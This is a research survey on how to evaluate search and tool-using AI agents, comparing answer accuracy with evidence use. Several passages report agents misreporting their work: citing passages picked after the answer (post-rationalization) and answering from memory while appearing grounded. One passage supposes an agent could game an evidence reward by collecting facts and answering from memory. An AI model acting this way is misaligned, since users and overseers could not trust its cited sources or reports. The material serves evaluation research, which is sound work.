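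Kimi judged each document separately, so it could count an answer pieced together from two pages as unsupported. This may explain some of Firecrawl's seven cases. A looser definition, which counts any appearance of the correct answer's text as evidence, would raise the number of questions with evidence. That text appeared somewhere in what the agent saw for 57 of Brave's 75 wrong answers, but Kimi found sufficient evidence for only 33 questions in total. In at least 24 of those 57 cases, the text was present but Kimi found no document that established the answer.

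The correctly answered questions also differed between services, even though accuracy was nearly equal. Only ten questions were answered correctly with all three services, while 44 were with at least one. Selvam and Ghosh ran each service once, so some of this variation might also occur between two runs with the same service.

### Reporting the outcome of each question

Researchers who score both answers and evidence can count the four outcomes if they keep each question's two scores together. *CrossPanel* (2026), a test on scientific figures, pairs the scores for 251 questions. Its joint score gives credit only if the answer is correct and all four facts needed for it are supported. It also reports how many correct answers come with an explicit factual error.

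*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports outcome counts for 15 search agents on financial questions. One question is what share of US social media advertising revenue went to Meta. It has separate criteria for Meta's filing, an industry report, the figures in them, the calculation and the final answer of 72.45%. An answer is right if it meets all the answer criteria, and fully supported if it also meets all the evidence criteria. The criteria could be split into these two types for 118 of the 123 questions.

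| Model | Right, complete evidence | Right, incomplete evidence | Wrong, partial progress | Wrong, no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 84 | 8 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82 | 9 | 26 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68 | 9 | 31 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51 | 27 | 31 | 9 |

GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash were almost equally accurate, with 77 and 78 correct answers. But Gemini's evidence was incomplete for 27 of its correct answers, and GLM's for only nine. The difference seems to come from how they handled sources. Gemini did slightly better on the criteria for finding the right figures (81.2% against 79.5%), but much worse on those for identifying suitable sources (66.6% against 80.8%).

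The judge, GLM-5.1, had access only to the final response, so Gemini may have used good sources without naming them. GLM-5.1 is also from the same family as GLM-5.3-Flash and might score that model's citation style more highly, although its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 responses.

Across all 15 agents, 201 of 1,150 correct answers (17%) had incomplete evidence. Of the 620 wrong answers, about three quarters earned credit for some of the research. These counts do not show how many wrong answers had complete evidence, because Wang and colleagues put all partial progress in one column. Splitting that column would distinguish failures to find evidence from failures to use it.

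When a threshold for adequate evidence would be arbitrary, researchers can report the average evidence-F1 separately for right and wrong answers. They can also compare an agent with its baseline on the joint outcome, "correct with adequate evidence", by substituting it for "correct" in the paired formula for accuracy.

### Large changes in accuracy, none in evidence

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and evidence-F1 for all seven conditions, but only as separate averages. Each cell below gives accuracy, then evidence-F1, as percentages on GSM8K.

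| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-tool baseline | 85.44 / 73.41 | 91.40 / 80.39 | 90.72 / 78.76 |
| Function-call format | 84.84 / 74.03 | 78.56 / 80.63 | 86.76 / 79.09 |
| No-op tool | 30.64 / 72.56 | 50.92 / 79.18 | 48.84 / 78.93 |
| Full agent | 52.08 / 72.78 | 75.76 / 78.95 | 76.60 / 78.63 |
| One round of calls | 47.72 / 60.90 | 75.88 / 78.16 | 72.88 / 67.95 |
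| Answer supplied | 89.20 / 73.00 | 93.40 / 79.13 | 82.24 / 78.82 |
| Distractors removed | 52.48 / 84.99 | 79.72 / 90.18 | 76.00 / 100.00 |

Qwen3-4B's accuracy ranges from 30.64% with the no-op tool to 89.20% with the answer supplied, but its evidence-F1 differs by less than half a point between those two conditions. The other two models show the same pattern. It persists without the paraphrased questions, on which evidence-F1 is unreliable. On the remaining questions, Qwen3-4B's evidence-F1 is between 85% and 87% for the baseline, the no-op tool, the full agent and the supplied answer.

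Accuracy and evidence scores diverge mostly because of the task. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model can identify sentence 2 as relevant even if the calculator returns nothing, but it may then fail to reach the answer, 72. Evidence-F1 therefore shows that the agents could still identify the useful sentence and that most of their errors arose later.

With the no-op tool, many answers were wrong despite good evidence. On the original questions, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 34.4% and an average evidence-F1 of 84.1%. For the average to be that high, at least 68% of the answers must have scored 0.5 or more. Only 34.4% were correct, so at least a third of all answers were wrong but had an evidence-F1 of at least 0.5.

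Removing the distractors had the opposite effect, raising the Qwen3-4B agent's evidence-F1 by 12 points and its accuracy by 0.4. The average rose because the paraphrases were gone, not because the agent got better at choosing evidence. Its score on the original questions was already 84.78%.

Evidence-F1 also fell by more than ten points for Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini when the agent had only one round of calls. Some runs may have ended before the model listed its evidence. Qwen3-32B, which rarely needed a second call, lost less than a point.

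### Evidence and accuracy in opposite directions

On HotpotQA, the two scores can move in opposite directions. The cells again give accuracy, then evidence-F1.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-tool baseline | 74.79 / 53.03 | 84.15 / 50.99 | 87.06 / 45.48 |
| Function-call format | 70.92 / 48.28 | 83.98 / 49.95 | 85.66 / 56.30 |
| No-op tool | 56.69 / 17.42 | 82.07 / 46.58 | 84.87 / 53.74 |
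| Full agent | 72.32 / 45.53 | 83.03 / 45.40 | 86.44 / 53.87 |
| One round of calls | 69.97 / 43.14 | 83.19 / 45.68 | 86.22 / 54.19 |
| Answer supplied | 93.05 / 37.82 | 90.70 / 46.19 | 91.71 / 52.24 |
| Distractors removed | 74.40 / 47.57 | 84.82 / 49.63 | 86.67 / 100.00 |

Supplying the answer raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy but lowered its evidence-F1. The agent may have attended less to the passages, or it may have had no retrieved sentences to list as evidence, since the search returned the answer instead. The no-op tool result supports the second explanation. With empty search results, Qwen3-4B's evidence-F1 was only 17.42%, so it apparently built its evidence list largely from what the search returned.

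The larger models' results fit this second explanation. Their evidence-F1 was nearly the same whether the search worked, returned nothing or returned the answer, so they were probably choosing sentences directly from the prompt. When the search returned the answer, their accuracy rose by five to eight points, but their evidence-F1 changed by less than two.

Qwen3-4B with the no-op tool is also the clearest case of correct answers without named evidence. On the original questions, it answered 49.3% correctly with an average evidence-F1 of 10.9%. With that average, at most 22% of its answers can have reached an evidence-F1 of 50%, so at least 27% of all its answers were correct with an evidence-F1 below 50%. The model may still have drawn many of these answers from the passages but failed to list them.

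As a full agent, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly less accurate than its baseline (86.44% against 87.06%), but its evidence-F1 was more than eight points higher (53.87% against 45.48%). Retrieval did not cause the rise in evidence-F1, because the function-call format alone, with no tool, scored 56.30%, and adding the search tool lowered the score slightly.

The wording of the prompts may have caused the difference in evidence scores. If the unpublished HotpotQA prompts differed as the GSM8K ones did, the agent's prompt would have encouraged a longer list of supporting sentences. For a question with five gold sentences, a model that lists two of them gets an F1 of 0.57, while one that lists all five plus an irrelevant sentence gets 0.91, even though both could have read the passages equally well.

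This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect of the format on evidence-F1 evidently depends on the model. The same change of format lowered evidence-F1 by about five points for Qwen3-4B and one point for Qwen3-32B. With the full set of tools, the two models ended up 7.5 and 5.6 points below their baselines.

GPT-4.1-mini's rise, which appears in all five versions of the questions, is also unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, even if we count each of the 357 questions only once, assume the largest possible spread of scores and ignore the pairing. The format's effect is 10.8 points, nearly three times that standard error, whereas the difference in accuracy between agent and baseline is well within its own sampling error.

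### Tool-induced myopia in mathematics

Competition mathematics has a similar split, although there the answer comes with an argument instead of a list of passages. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses the term "tool-induced myopia" for cases in which a model uses the output of correctly working code in place of the reasoning that a solution needs.

One problem is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with algebra, then wrote a script that tried many starting numbers. The script found the three correct sets, which start at 1, 2 and 6 respectively. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others. The answer is right, but a search up to some limit can't rule out a larger solution.

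Fatahi Bayat and colleagues assembled PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems. Two people checked 40 problems and agreed with about three quarters of GPT-5's selections among them. The researchers used 1,000 of the PyMath problems to test seven models with and without a code interpreter, and kept the rest for training.

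Besides accuracy, they measured three aspects of the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. The first is the share of steps in the reference solution that the model's solution leaves out. For the second, GPT-5 compares the solutions with and without code and picks the one with fewer reasoning errors. The third is a score from a smaller model trained to judge individual steps. In cells with two figures, the figure without code comes first.

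| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reference steps missing (%) | Judge prefers the solution with code (%) | Step score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 / 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 / 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 / 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 / 68.5 |
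| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 / 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 / 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 / 43.3 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 / 71.1 |

On average, code raised accuracy by 5.5 points while all three reasoning measures got worse. The share of missing steps was the only measure that worsened for every model, by 0.7 to 5.0 points. It may be unfair to code, because it also counts steps as missing when a valid solution takes a different route from the reference.

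The judge preferred the solutions with code for two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The preference was slight for o4-mini but clear for Claude, at 58.6%. Yet Claude's step score fell by 20 points, the largest drop of any model. At least one of these two automatic judges must be an unreliable measure of Claude's reasoning.

The step score looks weaker than the GPT-5 judge. It is lowest for GPT-5, the most accurate model, and highest for GPT-4.1-mini. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such scorers struggle with the long solutions of reasoning models. But the GPT-5 judge also has a weakness, because some of the solutions it judged were GPT-5's own.

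Comparing only correct answers also makes the step scores harder to interpret. Code let o4-mini solve many problems that it could not solve otherwise, and these were probably harder. If the averages with code include them, the missing steps and lower step scores may partly reflect harder problems. Difficulty may also partly explain why reasoning was generally worse in solutions with more tool calls, since models may call the tool more often on harder problems.

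A manual check gives some support to the automatic measures. Among each model's solutions with correct answers, the researchers reviewed the ten that scored worst on the reasoning measures. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%) but not in the other 32. Because the sample included only the worst-scoring solutions, this percentage does not estimate how common the problem is overall.

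Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4.1's reasoning when it could run code. When they added a one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary ones with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. After they trained the model on pairs of better and worse solutions, the judge preferred its solutions in 58.2% of comparisons and accuracy rose to 27.6%, but its step score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

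## Tracing whether an agent used the evidence it found

A model can name the right passage without having used it to get the answer. For the problem about Natalia's clips, it can remember 72 and then pick out sentence 2. Changing the evidence is a more direct test. If the sentence said 50 friends instead of 48, a model that works from it would answer 75, while a model that recalls the published problem might still answer 72. If the sentence were removed, the prompt would contain no numbers from the story, so a confident 72 would almost certainly come from memory.

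An agent that finds more evidence does not necessarily use it. Pagadala and colleagues let two search agents see 20 results per search instead of five, in conversations that contained a wrong hint. Recall of the gold documents rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only about half a point (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). The evidence-use rate in *LiveBrowseComp* comes closer to measuring use, because it counts whether retrieved evidence appears in the model's later reasoning or answer. But a model can mention a fact that doesn't affect its answer.

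### Altering and removing documents

Comparing agents that found the evidence with agents that did not can be misleading, because an agent that already suspects the right answer can search for it by name and is then likely to find the gold document. Good guesses therefore tend to end up in the group with evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues studied agents on 366 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Those that retrieved gold evidence answered 73.8% correctly, and the others 2.2%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate search skill from searches guided by the model's knowledge in these results.

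*DeepStress* (2026) altered the evidence instead. It used a simulated search engine and, in one condition, made every relevant document false. Agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly, so those answers must have come from another source, most likely memory. Answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions depended more on the documents. The paper concludes that nobody should test search agents on HotpotQA without also running the models on the questions alone.

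An agent that follows altered evidence is using it, but may be relying on it too much. When Yang and colleagues altered web search results, their 14 models adopted the false information 68.0% of the time on average, and often abandoned correct answers they had given without tools. In some runs, the model's reasoning contained the right answer or doubts about the result. A test of evidence use therefore works best with facts that the model has no reason to doubt, such as how many clips an invented person sold.

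Researchers can test whether an agent used a document by removing it, without introducing false information. They can repeat this for each document. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran a search agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. For each document the agent had read, they deleted it and reran the search from that point. They combined three effects into one score: whether the final answer got worse, whether the next query found less gold evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns.

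One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but does not mention her party. This passage was not enough to answer the question, but the agent needed her name for its next search. Across 23,322 documents, there was almost no correlation (−0.026) between how much a document helped a model that saw nothing else and how much removing it hurt the agent. About 36% of the documents were useless on their own but seemed to help the search.

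That share is suspiciously high, at about eight such documents per question, because most HotpotQA questions need only two articles. Deleting any document changes the prompt, and even a small change can alter the model's later steps, whether or not the document mattered. The deletions that happened to improve a run would give a rough estimate of how much of the effect is noise. The proposed explanation has better support. Names that help distinguish relevant from irrelevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents.

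The same sensitivity affects an example in *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026). A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to decide whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two gold documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and measured how much the response changed. They classified one of the cited documents as having little influence and seven uncited ones as influential.

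The numbers do not support such a sharp contrast. Influence scores could range from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.97 across the ten documents, so the lowest must have been at least 0.65. Removing any one document evidently changed most of the response, and the cut-off for "influential" depended on the median score. A better measure would ignore the wording and record only whether the answer changed from yes to no. The method also needs 11 model runs per question with ten documents, and Faizan and Alharthi left it out of their main test on 7,405 questions.

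Removal has the opposite weakness when documents repeat one another. If the prompt also contains paraphrases of sentence 2, a model can still answer 72 after the experimenter deletes that sentence, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored it. The experimenter has to delete every version of a fact together.

### Citations added after the answer

A model may write its answer first and then attach a citation to whatever passage looks suitable, which researchers call post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for this with a test adapted from Wallat and colleagues (2025):

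1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of these sentences and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again. If the matching sentence now cites the passage with the planted words, the researchers count this as post-rationalization.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

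This test needs a comparison without the planted words. In the main version, removing the four words restores the original prompt. Because the model always chose its most likely next word, it then repeated its original answer, which did not cite the passage. Any switch to citing it was therefore due to the planted words. In another version, the researchers added the words to a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited this passage somewhere, but that does not by itself show a high rate of post-rationalization, because all of the original answers cited it too.

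The table gives the percentage of citations that moved to the planted words in the main version. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers had trained the three search agents from it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers to practice questions.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
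| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On the first three sets, which use Wikipedia, 145 of the base model's 1,123 citations moved, or about one in eight. Reinforcement learning did not lower the rate. The only statistically significant difference was a three-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. It also gave every model the same passages, so it does not show how the agents cite sources they have found themselves.

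These rates may overstate the problem. With the planted words, the passage contains part of the claim, so a model following the instruction to use only the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applies.

The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model passes if it remembers that Ledger played the Joker, then finds his article and sticks to it. Replacing Ledger's name with another actor's throughout the passages would help catch this, because a model relying on memory would still answer "Ledger".

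### Did the agent compute, see and give the right value?

When a tool always returns the same output for the same input, researchers can rerun an agent's calls and find exactly where it lost the answer. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* with PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. They reran a pool of 200 multiple-choice questions, dropped 42 that were faulty, and gave agents the remaining 158, of which 137 had numerical answers. The questions require the tool, since no model got more than 46.2% right without it.

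PHREEQC writes its results to a report that can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. In one condition, the report appeared directly in the conversation, shortened if it was very long. In the other, the program saved the report as a file and gave the agent a table of contents, so the agent could open the parts it needed. Many developers now handle long tool outputs this way to use fewer tokens.

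One question asks for the pH of water after a little sulfuric acid is added, with the options 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1 set up the simulation correctly and had the program write the pH to a second file, shorter than the program's report. The report listed the pH as 2.751, the correct option, and the second file listed it as 2.75065. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. It read the second file, truncated the value to 2.750 instead of rounding it, and chose that option.

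To find such cases without a human or model judge, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulator calls from 5,773 runs and searched every tool output the agents had received. For each numerical question, they checked whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it. On the pH question, GPT-5.1 had computed and seen the correct value but did not answer with it.

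In the table, "file, named" means the instructions also told the agent to take its answer from the report rather than from its own files.

| Model and delivery of the report | Report unopened (%) | Correct value computed (%) | Seen, if computed (%) | Answered correctly, if seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, in conversation | 0.0 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.1, file | 53.0 | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
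| GPT-5.1, file, named | 1.6 | 50.7 | 92.1 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.2, in conversation | 0.0 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2, file | 60.3 | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.2, file, named | 0.0 | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, in conversation | 0.0 | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4, file | 41.8 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4, file, named | 0.0 | 78.5 | 96.7 | 99.0 |

When the report was a file, the three GPT models did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with 10.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often as before, but they saw it less often and used it less reliably. Multiplying the last three columns gives the share of questions that an agent answered correctly after computing and seeing the value. For GPT-5.2, this share fell from about 60% to 47%.

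In 5% to 31% of the correct numerical answers, depending on the agent and condition, the correct value had never appeared in anything the agent read. In most of these cases, the agent had computed a different number and picked the nearest option.

The runs compared so far were separate, so the agents may have set up different simulations. To isolate the effect of how the agent received the report, the researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions and stopped each one after its first successful simulation. They continued each run from that point three times with the report in the conversation and three times with the report as a file. The agent could still read files but could not run another simulation. It answered 280 of 393 correctly with the report in the conversation and 243 with the file, a loss of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

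Poor rounding alone does not explain the loss. When told to round correctly but not which file to use, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were correct in about 82% of the cases where they had seen the value. GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated number in 17 of the 25 cases where truncating and rounding led to different options. Naming the report raised accuracy to about 99% in cases where the models had seen the value. Overall accuracy was only 66.8% for GPT-5.2 and 61.7% for GPT-5.1, because the models often computed the wrong value in the first place.

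The size of the loss depends on the answer options being unusually close, typically differing only in the last digit. If cut-off answers count as correct, GPT-5.2's loss in the separate runs shrinks from 8.4 to 2.8 points, but GPT-5.1's only falls from 10.8 to 8.5. The agent's own file is also genuine simulator output, so an answer of 2.750 has a source but is copied inaccurately. GPT-5.4 made the same choice of file when it had to write in a number instead of picking an option, even though extra digits did not count against it in that version. It left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions and got 57% of those right, compared with 65% of the others.

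The same checks would work for a calculator. On the problem about Natalia's clips, an agent that sends 48 + 48 × 2 never computes 72, while an agent that receives 72 and answers 24 fails at the last step. The checks are harder to apply to a search engine, whose results can change, and to answers that a page can word in many ways. Even with a simulator, finding the right number in a tool output does not prove that the agent read it as the answer, because the number might belong to another quantity. The researchers read 58 numerical runs by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 52.

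### Grounding in the reasoning steps

For search agents, the alternative is to judge each reasoning step against the evidence the agent had found. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that does this. Three experts labelled 190 runs containing more than 1,800 steps. GPT-4.1-mini then applied the same labels to 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

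A run's groundedness score is the share of its reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved evidence supports. A model's score is the average of its runs' scores. If a model has two runs, with one of four steps supported in the first and one of two in the second, it scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375.

All the agents were versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the four trained by reinforcement learning gave better answers than the few-shot version, which had a few worked examples in its prompt, and the fourth was about equal to it. But the few-shot version had the highest groundedness score, at 0.27. So training for correct answers did not make the reasoning better grounded, which fits what Khan and Bhuyan found for citations with two of the same agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch.

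A score of 0.27 may understate how well an agent used its evidence. The agents did much better on steps that summarise evidence, where Search-R1 scored 0.63, than on steps that plan the next search, where every agent scored below 0.2. A plan such as "I should look up the singer's earlier bands" has little factual content for a document to support. The first reasoning step also comes before any search. If the judge marks it as unsupported, an agent with two reasoning steps can score at most 0.5. Agents that plan more may therefore score lower even if they don't ignore evidence.

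Shao and colleagues also counted how often an agent answered without finding evidence that was both clear and sufficient. The base model did so in 63.1% of runs, the few-shot version in 51.1% and the trained agents in 35.3%. Part of this improvement may come from better searching, since an agent that finds good evidence more often has fewer chances to make this mistake. But the trained agents were also more reluctant to answer than the base model at every level of evidence. As a result, they failed to answer despite good evidence in 8.5% of runs, compared with 2.4% for the few-shot version.

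Their caution made sense, because the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% without any. Easy questions probably lead to both better evidence and more correct answers, so this does not show that the evidence caused the difference. The researchers also gave some agents the evidence that others had collected. Search-R1's word-overlap score rose by 1.27 points on average, and the base model's by 2.42. The base model had more room to improve, but it could evidently use good evidence that another agent had found.

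### True evidence for a different question

An agent can use the evidence it found and still answer incorrectly if that evidence answers a different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which an agent is asked which film officially won Best Picture. The agent finds a true statement about which film the presenters first announced as the winner, and gives that film as its answer.

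To test how often this happens, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to rewrite questions into similar-looking ones with different answers. They then added documents to the original question's search results that contained nothing false and correctly answered the rewritten question. They tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three runs per question before and after adding the documents.

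Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on xbench, a test of web research, where Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3% to 52.0% and gave the answer to the rewritten question in 27.0% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same questions, possibly because it rarely opened the added documents. In a sample of 100 runs of each model, excerpts from these documents appeared in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in only two.

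The 27.0% may include mistakes that the model would have made anyway, because the answer to a similar question is a natural wrong answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues define this rate only for runs with the added documents. It would help to know how often the agents gave the same wrong answers without them, just as the citation test needs a run without planted words. Tongyi's results on questions it had previously answered correctly are better evidence. It switched to the answer to the rewritten question in 20.7% of those runs.

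The added documents can also mislead an agent without supplying its final answer. One question asked for a chemical compound's identification number in the PubChem database, and an added document gave a molecular weight of 325.8. Tongyi correctly treated the figure as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number. In other cases the documents helped. Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one run Gemini used the answer to the rewritten question as a clue.

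GPT-5 mini used the wrong answers in 20.7% of runs. This fell to 14.3% when a prompt instructed it to keep the exact conditions of the question in view and to say what each piece of evidence supports. But its accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so it must have made other mistakes in many of the runs where it avoided those answers.

These errors would pass some citation checks because the cited page is accurate, is on the right subject, and contains the agent's answer. A judge has to compare the page with the question's exact conditions to notice that it is about something other than what the question asks about.

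### Rewarding agents for retrieving the evidence

If training rewards only the final answer, an agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that finds every fact it needs. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for the evidence. Its agents search a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object, such as "Andrew Wood, member of, Malfunkshun". The paper calls an answer correct if it matches the reference, reached if it appears in something the agent retrieved, and supported if the retrieved facts together establish it.

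Such a reward requires a list of the supporting facts for each question, which takes a lot of work to compile afterwards, so the researchers build the list while writing the questions. They start with a simple question and replace a name in it with a description based on another fact. For example, a question about Andrew Wood's earlier band could become a question about the earlier band of Mother Love Bone's singer. Each replacement adds the new fact to the list, and software checks that the listed facts still lead to the answer.

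During training, the agent earns a reward equal to the share of these facts that it retrieves, with each fact counted only once. Retrieving all of them earns as much as a correct answer that the agent also reached in the database. When repeat retrievals also earned a reward, the share of searches that fetched a listed fact the agent already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%.

The results below are for GTSQA, a test that comes with lists of supporting facts.

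| Agent | Correct (%) | Answer reached (%) | Supporting facts retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoG | 39.33 | 35.70 | 25.38 |
| ToG | 42.36 | 50.99 | 37.34 |
| KG-R1 | 47.73 | 61.41 | 54.05 |
| FoG without the evidence reward | 46.97 | 61.02 | 51.43 |
| FoG | 50.52 | 65.34 | 58.64 |

PoG answered 39.33% of the questions correctly but retrieved the answer for only 35.70%. It must therefore have answered at least 3.63% of all questions, or 9.2% of those it got right, without retrieving the correct answer. The true share could be much higher, because an agent can also retrieve the right answer and then give a wrong one. For the other agents, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so it can't show whether they did this too.

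The comparison between the two versions of FoG is the fairest, since only the reward differs. The evidence reward raised the share of supporting facts retrieved by 7.2 points and accuracy by 3.6. On a second test, WikiWebQuestions, the gains were 5.4 and 2.6 points. Retrieving better evidence did not reduce accuracy, at least for these small models and relatively short questions. But the trained agent still missed 41% of the supporting facts on GTSQA.

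The reward also depends on what the agent retrieves, not what it uses. An agent could learn to earn the full reward by collecting all the facts and then answering from memory. Altering one retrieved fact in a sample of runs and checking whether the answer changes with it would show whether the agents trained by Sun, Zhao and colleagues rely on their evidence or only gather it.

Khan and Bhuyan propose a training signal that comes closer to measuring whether a model used the evidence it cites. During training, software would insert a few of the model's own words into an uncited passage and penalise the model if it switched its citation to that passage. But in their test, the inserted words always came at the end of the passage. An agent trained the same way might learn only to avoid citing the ends of passages, so the position of the words would have to vary.
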